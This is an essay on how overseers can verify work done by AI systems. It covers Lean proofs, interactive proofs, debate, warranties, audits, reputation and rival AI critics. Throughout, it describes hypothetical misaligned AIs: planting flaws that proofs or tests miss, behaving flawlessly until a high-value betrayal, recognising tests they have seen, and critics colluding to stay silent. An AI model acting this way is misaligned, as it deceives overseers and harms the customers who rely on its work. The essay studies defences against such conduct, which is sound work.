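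A certificate can persuade people to make the effort to understand an argument. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians have been trying to follow the argument ever since, and that they know it is worth understanding because it came with a Lean proof.

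Certificates also protect buyers from a seller who makes many attempts and shows only the successes. OpenAI's model tried roughly 4,000 problems, and the release covers 372 groups of results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If 1% of the approximately 3,600 failed attempts had produced a wrong proof that looked right, the release would contain 36 false results, about a tenth of the total. Lean would reject all 36, however many attempts the model had made.

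### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A formal proof guarantees only the statement it proves. The Xena post warns that readers need to run some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and that by mid-November nobody had done so systematically for OpenAI's release. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, quotes a finding that about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

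OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, so this wasn't deception. But a buyer who saw that a paper "came with Lean code" and didn't check further would have been wrong about roughly one theorem in eight.

The Lean code can also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof, so the user would not learn from it that the original contained an error.

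Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. The paper's claim is therefore stronger than the one the code supports. Bastounis and colleagues say only that the Lean proof doesn't verify the paper, not that the paper is wrong. An overseer who needs only the theorem can rely on the code, but one who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step separately.

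They also argue that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical prose in general, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out good translations of particular texts. *Unit* (2026) proposes making the comparison easier for people by giving each concept and step in the written proof its own named counterpart in the formal one.

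Experts can also disagree about whether a formal statement captures the real problem. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory has a sound mathematical basis. Physicists use the theory to describe most of the fundamental forces. Five physicists checked that the formal version, about a million lines of Lean, corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

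The mathematician Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI had proved a weak form of existence that the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes. His objection applies even if all million lines of the proof are correct. A buyer who agrees with him has a valid proof of something other than what they asked for.

A misaligned AI could create such a gap on purpose. Suppose a company asks for proof that its payment system never pays two invoices with the same number. The AI could prove this and still let the system treat "42" and "042" as different numbers, so that a supplier gets paid twice. The company's staff would have to find the problem in the definition of an invoice number. The definitions are much less to read than the whole program, but a large formal project can contain thousands of them. The proof also doesn't cover properties the company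 forgot to ask for, such as whether the system leaks customers' bank details.

Most software buyers rely on tests, which take less work than proofs but cover only the inputs someone thought to try. The tests can also be wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks for AI, and judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. If tests that experts prepared for a public benchmark are this unreliable, a company should be careful about accepting an AI's work just because it passes the company's own tests.

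Much valuable work, including the fuzzy tasks that worried Bowkis and colleagues, has no precise specification. Nobody knows how to state in Lean what makes a research plan promising, so an overseer who insisted on certificates would have to do such work without AI.

### Questioning a stronger prover

A certificate is a fixed document, but an overseer can sometimes learn more by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover with much more. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and someone else claims that the balls have different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, chooses at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls are the same colour, the other person can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about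 one in a million.

The same idea can establish that a program has no bad inputs, a claim that may have no short written proof. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced the method in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992). Suppose a program receives two bits, *x* and *y*, and misbehaves only when both are 1. The overseer turns the program into a formula, here *xy*, that equals 1 on bad inputs and 0 on good ones. The formula's values on all four inputs add up to the number of bad inputs, which is 1. A dishonest AI claims that the number is 0.

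1. The overseer asks for the total over both values of *y*, written as a formula in *x*. The true answer is *x*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 and would expose the lie. The AI has to send a false formula whose values add up to 0, such as 2*x* − 1.
2. The overseer picks a random number for *x*, say 5. The AI's formula gives 9, while the true total is 5. The two formulas agree only at *x* = 1, so a random choice almost always leaves the AI with another false claim to defend.
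3. The overseer asks for a formula in *y* with *x* fixed at 5. The true answer is 5*y*. The AI needs values at 0 and 1 that add up to 9, so it sends something like 5*y* + 2.
4. The overseer picks a random number for *y*, say 7, and works out *xy* directly. The result is 35, but the AI's formula gives 37, so the overseer knows that the AI has lied.

The overseer could try all four inputs if there were only two bits. Trying every input with 1,000 bits would take about 10<sup>301</sup> runs of the program, whereas the questioning takes 1,000 rounds.

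But an honest AI has to calculate the true totals, which in general would also take it an impossibly long time. In *Delegating Computation* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed interactive proofs that keep the prover's work feasible for a broad class of feasible computations. These proofs let a verifier confirm that an AI ran an agreed calculation correctly, but not that it was the right calculation to run, so they leave the same specification gap as formal proofs. Debate between two AIs applies the idea of questioning a stronger party to claims that nobody can state formally.

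### Training models to write checkable answers

When neither kind of proof is available, developers can train a model to write answers that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on school mathematics problems. A strong model wrote solutions, and a much smaller model learned to judge whether they were correct. In some rounds, the researchers rewarded the strong model for correct solutions that the small model accepted. In other rounds, they rewarded it for wrong solutions that the small model accepted, to teach the small model to resist deception.

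As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging solutions from the helpful role and worse at judging those from the deceptive role. Such training would therefore help an overseer whose AI is honest, but a model can also learn to write errors that people are more likely to miss.

Training for checkable solutions made answers clearer but produced only about half the accuracy gain of training for correct answers alone. If a model got 60% of problems right at first and training for correctness raised that to 80%, training for checkability would raise it to about 70%. An overseer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones may still prefer the model trained for checkability, because extra correct answers are of little use if they are mixed with errors that nobody can identify.

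The researchers also needed to know the correct answers in order to give the rewards. That is easy for school mathematics and much harder for work that nobody can evaluate.

### When complexity is a bad sign

Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023) found in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* that a buyer can be wrong to treat complexity as a sign that a seller is hiding flaws. In their model, a designer chooses a product's quality and how complex it is. More complexity makes it harder for the buyer to learn the quality before accepting or rejecting the product.

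Whether a developer gains from making a program complex depends on whether the company buying it would accept it unchecked. In the example of the $100,000 program and the flaw that costs $1 million, the company should refuse an unchecked program if the chance of misalignment is more than about 9%. If the company puts the chance at 2%, it would accept the program unchecked. A check could then only lose the developer the sale, so the developer has no reason to make checking easy. At 20%, the company would refuse an unchecked program, and the developer can win the sale only with one simple enough to check.

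Complexity can be a sign that buyers trust the designer. Asriyan and colleagues found that products become more complex and better when the designer's interests are closer to the buyer's. Stronger demand or weaker competition among designers also makes products more complex, but worse.

Two changes may be affecting AI work at once. Work could become more complicated for good reasons as models become better aligned, but it could also become more complicated and worse if companies rush to buy from a few developers. An overseer can't tell which has happened from the length of a program. Asking for a simpler version would help more, since an honest supplier should be able to provide one or explain why it can't. Even this may fail with a misaligned AI that cares more about planting a flaw than about having its work accepted.

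### Blunt rules

Overseers can also simplify the rules under which they accept work. Brunnermeier argues that financial authorities should move from finely tuned rules to strict, blunt ones if AI systems come to understand the authorities better than the authorities understand them. Each detail of a finely tuned rule gives such a system something to exploit. Deciding case by case doesn't solve this, because an AI can learn the patterns in an authority's decisions. Having an AI write more complicated rules doesn't solve it either, because the public couldn't follow them.

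He supports this with a result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. Under Carroll's assumptions, a principal who doesn't know everything an agent could do and wants protection against the worst case does best with a simple contract that pays the agent a fixed share of the output.

Blunt rules sacrifice some gains because they penalise good and bad risks alike. Brunnermeier calls them a retreat and says authorities should admit this. Of the three jobs from the last section, a company that judges each one correctly delegates the sales dashboard and the billing totals but not the login system, and gains $162,500. If it instead bans AI work wherever a flaw could cost more than $1 million, it delegates only the dashboard and gains $82,500.

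But the company may overestimate its ability to find flaws in the login system. If it delegates that job too, it loses $165,000 there, which leaves it $2,500 worse off on average than if it had delegated nothing. The blunt rule is then $85,000 better, and nobody has to estimate how many planted flaws a check would find. With these figures, the rule is worth having only if that mistake is more than about 48% likely. The case for the rule is stronger when a misaligned AI can influence the company's estimate, for example by doing flawless work while reviewers are deciding how far to trust it.

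Brunnermeier finds two problems with requiring a person to approve important AI actions. If approval is required too often, people approve everything without thinking. And someone who can't understand an action can only approve it blindly, which makes that person liable without giving anyone control.

He prefers to keep some markets separate, with slow and simple trading that people can continue if the AI-dominated markets fail. This is somewhat less efficient in normal times, but it also keeps human traders in practice. Similarly, a company that reserves its login system for its own programmers still has people who can write one if it has to stop using the AI.

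## Warranties, reputation, audits and rival AIs

Buyers of used cars usually guard against lemons by asking for a warranty, going to a reputable dealer or paying a mechanic to inspect the engine, rather than by asking for a simpler car. Akerlof named guarantees, brand names and licences as institutions that counter the problem. An overseer of AI work can try the same remedies, and can also have a second AI search the first one's work for flaws.

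### Warranties

A warranty can reveal quality because it costs a bad seller more than a good one. In the earlier example, five careful developers have AIs with a 1% chance of being misaligned, and five careless developers have AIs with a 9% chance. Customers' checks find half of all planted flaws, and each flaw they miss costs them $1 million. A developer that promised to repay this loss would expect to pay $5,000 per program if careful and $45,000 if careless.

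The warranty raises a careless developer's cost from $30,000 to $75,000. At a price of $74,000, four of the five careful developers can make money, while a careless one would lose $1,000 on every program. Without warranties, all five careful developers left the market. To offer this warranty, a developer only has to know how careful it has been, not where any flaw is.

But the warranty pays only if the customer discovers the flaw and proves where it came from. If customers manage this for only one surviving flaw in ten, the expected payouts fall to $500 and $4,500, and a careless developer can offer the same warranty and still make $39,500 per program. A planted flaw can stay inactive until the warranty has expired, and the derivatives model shows that a seller can make cheating hard to prove even after the losses. If the customer's own staff have changed the code since delivery, each side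 can blame the other.

Whoever backs a warranty must also be able to pay the claims. Suppose 1,000 customers each buy a program with a 2.5% chance of a surviving flaw, and each claim pays $1 million. If the flaws are independent, about 25 customers will claim, for a total of $25 million, and an insurer with $50 million in reserve is safe. Suppose instead that all the programs come from one model, which has a 5% chance of being misaligned and would then leave flaws in about half of them. There is then a 5% chance of about 500 claims, for $500 million, and otherwise there are none. The average payout is still $25 million, but the insurer now has a 5% chance of going bankrupt.

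Few buyers can get such a promise. In 2025 the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic generally capped the developer's liability at about what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months, so a company that paid $60,000 for a program and lost $1 million could recover at most $60,000. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers leave generative AI out of general liability policies, though some specialist insurers sell cover for AI failures.

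### Liability in a market of AI experts

A liability rule can work very well if nobody has to enforce it. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both sides. Four experts competed for four customers, each equally likely to have a big or a small problem. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, and an expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, but only the experts knew which kind each customer had.

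With no rules and no instructions about their aims, the experts always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, and no customer approached them. When the experts were liable for solving the problem, every customer took part. The experts still overcharged, but they solved every problem.

The simulation enforced liability by removing the option to give a cheap treatment for a big problem. Customers didn't have to notice the fraud, prove it or collect damages, the steps where a warranty on AI work is likely to fail. Under a weaker rule, experts could charge only for the treatment they had given. Customers came, but the experts without instructions still left big problems unsolved.

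Telling the experts to maximise the joint payoff almost eliminated fraud, even with no rule in place. A developer whose AI follows such instructions hardly needs a warranty, but an overseer can't count on a misaligned AI to follow them.

### Reputation

Reputation deters cheating when exposure costs a seller more future business than the cheating gains. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* gives a rough formula for agents that hire one another:

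expected cost of cheating = *p* × *g* × δ/(1 − δ)

Here *g* is what an agent gains on each job from passing as reliable, *p* is the chance that a client catches it cheating, and δ is how much it values the next job relative to this one. If *g* is $10,000 and δ is 0.99, the agent's reputation is worth $990,000 in future jobs. A 2% chance of being caught is an expected loss of $19,800, which is enough to deter the agent from cheating for $10,000. A 1% chance is an expected loss of $9,900, which is just too little.

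The formula assumes that the agent gains the same amount each time it cheats. A misaligned AI could instead work honestly until one job offered far more than its reputation was worth. In this example, a betrayal worth more than $990,000 to the AI would not be deterred even if it were sure to be caught.

An overseer may learn very little about whether an AI is misaligned from its long record of good work. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of being misaligned and completes 1,000 small jobs without a flaw. If a misaligned AI would sabotage 1% of all jobs and the overseer would find every flaw, this record would reduce the chance of misalignment to about two in a million. If a misaligned AI would sabotage only jobs worth more than $10 million, the chance would still be 5%.

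A record is also useful only if it belongs to the system that will do the next job. A developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes that agents' public records expire whenever the underlying model changes. This would stop users from trusting a new model because of an old model's record, but each new model would start with almost no record.

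Buyers may not use reputation well even when they can track it. Erlei and Meub ran their markets for 16 rounds, with and without letting customers recognise individual experts. When experts were told to maximise their own payoff, recognition cut the customers' total income from $160 to $55, less than the $102 they could have made by staying out of the market. When experts were given no aim, recognition raised customers' income from $103 to $184. In both cases most experts kept planning to cheat, and customers kept returning because prices were low. Each customer knew only its own history, so shared reviews might work better.

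### Audits and certification

A buyer can also test a seller on tasks whose answers the buyer already knows. In the model of *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, this separates good agents from bad ones if a bad agent would lose more by faking competence than it would gain from being trusted. In a simulation where good agents were right 92% of the time and bad ones 55%, the share of correct work in the market jumped from about 65% to 92% once faking became a net loss. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and do not come from a real market.

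In the model, false claims of ability are honest mistakes by weak agents. But a capable misaligned AI can do the test tasks as easily as an aligned one, so the test can't tell them apart. A behavioural test would have to catch the AI misbehaving, and standard alignment tests have failed to identify AI models that researchers deliberately misaligned.

Certification may do more to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. An auditor can examine budgets, test records and security without having to find flaws in the program itself. Suppose an auditor classifies 80% of the ten developers correctly. A program from a certified developer is then worth 0.8 × $84,000 + 0.2 × $36,000 = $74,400 to a customer. That covers the costs of even the careful developer with the highest costs, though a careful developer that the auditor misjudges would still have to leave the market.

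California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. The Associated Press reported that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord in September 2026 covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. None of these measures provides for an inspection of the payment system that a particular customer receives.

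Buyers must then decide whether to trust the auditor. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* suggests that certifiers publish signed test records that anyone can reproduce, and post a bond that they lose if a repeat shows they exaggerated. Repeating the tests would catch invented results, but not a biased choice of tests. Publishing the records also makes the tests public, and a misaligned AI is more likely to recognise a test it has seen before.

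### A second AI as critic

An overseer who hires a critic can focus on confirming the flaws it reports, which is usually easier than finding them. For the $100,000 program, with a 5% chance of misalignment and a check that costs $10,000, increasing the detection rate from 50% to 90% raises the break-even loss from $3.4 million to $17 million.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike described an experiment in which people found modestly more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by an AI. He also proposed measuring this help by secretly adding a subtle flaw to a real answer and seeing whether reviewers find it more often with the critic than without. He left open how an overseer can know when to trust a critic whose own work is too hard to check.

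Newer critics can be much more accurate. *VeRA* (2026) compared a single judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with a structured debate on 195 proposed answers to 58 problems. About 55% of the answers the single judge accepted were correct, compared with 92.5% of those the debate accepted. The debate still rejected about 21 of the 58 correct answers. It also used up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

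How well debate works also depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) collected 507 human decisions and more than 75,000 AI decisions on unfamiliar scientific topics, and its title states the main finding. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about weak judges, but it graded its mathematics problems on final answers and left open what happens when arguments are obfuscated.

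The overseer also has to decide how to reward the critic. In *AI safety via market making*, one AI predicts what a person will end up believing, and another is rewarded for finding arguments that move the person away from that prediction, much as a trader profits from information that moves a price. A commenter objected that the person must then follow the whole argument. For example, adding 1,024 numbers two at a time takes 1,023 steps, but two debaters who disagree about the total can narrow their dispute to a single addition in about ten steps.

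### Debate when neither AI can find the flaw

Narrowing a dispute works only if the honest debater can tell which step is false, and an obfuscated argument prevents that. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to know:

1. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities that the subclaims are true.
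3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge. The prover scores points if it was right about the direction of the estimator's errors, and more for larger errors.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The estimator lost under the old rules because it couldn't find the false step, but under these rules the prover can expect to gain only if it can find a mistake in the probabilities.

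The main theorem concerns a debate with *d* rounds of splitting:

- An honest prover that can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable, expects to score at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>.
- Against any prover, some estimator can hold the average score to P(prover is right)/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η.

The estimator can make η smaller by computing more, and it needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. The overseer can therefore infer from a score close to the honest level that the prover is nearly always right. But the computation also grows as 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

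The number ρ measures how much an argument depends on each piece of evidence. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose the question is whether most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, a mistake in one of them would change the answer, so ρ is 50. An honest prover with only unstable arguments will lose, so the method rejects some good work to keep out bad work.

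Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the theorem's definition of stability in a version dated July 2026. Four of them then improved on the result in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In the new method, the second debater either shows that an argument is too sensitive or picks a subclaim at random, with carefully chosen odds. Honest play is then the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question instead of on average.

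For an argument with 99 subclaims at each of three levels, checking everything takes 99³ = 970,299 judgments. If ρ is 4 at each level, one random path has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of reaching a false claim, so a few hundred debates will almost certainly expose a lie. Li and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if it uses only people's judgments and no information about how they reach them.

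Software with one fatal flaw is close to the worst case for this method. Suppose the payment system is safe only if all 2,000 of its functions are. Splitting the functions in half 11 times gives a ρ of 2 at each step, and 2<sup>11</sup> is 2,048, so checking random paths takes at least as much work as checking every function. A critic that can find the flaw will point it out. For flaws that no critic can find, debate helps most when the system has backup checks, because its safety then doesn't depend on any single function.

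### Competition between AIs with different aims

Competition might also help when every available AI has a goal the overseer doesn't share. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who takes advice from AIs built by rival drug companies. Suppose drug A is worth 6 to a patient and drug B is worth 8. Company A's AI adds 5 for its own drug and subtracts 5 for the rival's, so it values A at 11 and B at 3. Company B's AI does the reverse, so it values A at 1 and B at 13. Both AIs are biased, but their valuations average to 6 for A and 8 for B, which is what the drugs are worth to the patient.

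Now suppose the doctor compares the AIs and uses only the one that serves her patients best. If she were getting worse advice than an aligned AI would give, either AI could switch to honest advice and be the one she uses. That switch would help the patients, and its average effect on the two AIs equals its effect on the patients, so at least one AI would gain by switching. Bad advice therefore can't be an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour.

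Collina and colleagues proved that the user does almost as well as with an aligned AI if some weighted average of the AIs' aims is close to the user's own. If the average differs from the user's aims by at most ε, the user loses at most 2ε. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

To see how often such an average exists, they made 100 AI raters by rewording one prompt. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single rater on moral questions and 71% less on film ratings. An unweighted average did worse than the best single rater on film ratings. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the theory to many users with different aims, provided developers can tailor models to each user.

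Whether rival AIs expose a planted flaw depends on what they disagree about. If only one AI can use a backdoor, its rivals gain by exposing it, just as rival companies gain by exposing a bias towards one company's drug. But if every AI aims to reduce human oversight, every weighted average of their aims includes that aim, so no amount of competition removes it.

The theorem also assumes that the user can work out how well each AI would serve her and draw correct conclusions from what it tells her. An overseer who can't find the flaws in a program can't do this, so the result is better evidence about biased advice than about hidden flaws. Collina and colleagues call for methods that don't depend on computationally implausible behaviour.

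### Shared blind spots

Several critics are much better than one only if they miss different flaws. If each of three critics independently misses half of all planted flaws, together they miss 12.5%, which raises the break-even loss from $3.4 million to $13.6 million before counting their fees. If all three miss the same flaws, together they still miss 50%, so the second and third add nothing.

Real models' errors fall somewhere between independent and identical, and better models' errors may be closer to identical. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors became more similar as the models became more capable. Using a different type of critic may not help much, since *Decision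 Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models erred in the same places.

Letting critics talk to each other can make this harder to notice. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studied AI panels that judged whether code was correct. Most of their disagreement disappeared after the first round, and most of it would have disappeared if each model had answered again alone. Final agreement is therefore poor evidence that the code is correct. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that panels built from one model mostly shifted their thresholds for accepting a claim and added little new information.

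An overseer can collect each critic's first opinion separately and send disputed cases to a person. The overseer can also use Leike's method of adding known flaws to measure how often several critics miss the same one. Both remedies work better against accidental flaws than deliberate ones, because an AI that knows its critics' blind spots can put flaws there.

### Collusion

Critics might also see a flaw and agree not to report it. The competition theorem doesn't rule this out, because an equilibrium requires only that no AI can gain by changing its behaviour alone. In debate, the AIs could collude in the same way if they care about something more than winning. There is some evidence of milder cooperation. Erlei and Meub cite two studies in which AI agents in simulated markets showed a tendency to collude without an explicit agreement.

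The usual reply is that one honest critic is enough to expose a flaw. If five critics each independently have a 20% chance of reporting a flaw, the chance that at least one does is 67%. But if they are copies that reason the same way, it may be only 20%. The overseer can improve the odds by using models from different developers, preventing them from communicating, and offering a large reward for each confirmed flaw. Rewarding only confirmed flaws also discourages false alarms, but a critic may still value the shared aim more than the reward.

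Researchers have tried to detect collusion with monitors that use activity inside the models. According to *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), these monitors score nearly perfectly on existing tests, mostly because the tests reveal the answer, for example by letting the monitor see the outcome. With better controls, the monitors still detect a collusive goal, but none can yet detect the decision to collude without raising many false alarms.

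An overseer can test more directly whether critics are staying silent by planting a flaw they should be able to find. Critics that don't report it are either colluding or less capable than they seemed, and the overseer shouldn't rely on them in either case. Even critics that report it may stay silent about flaws they recognise as another AI's work.
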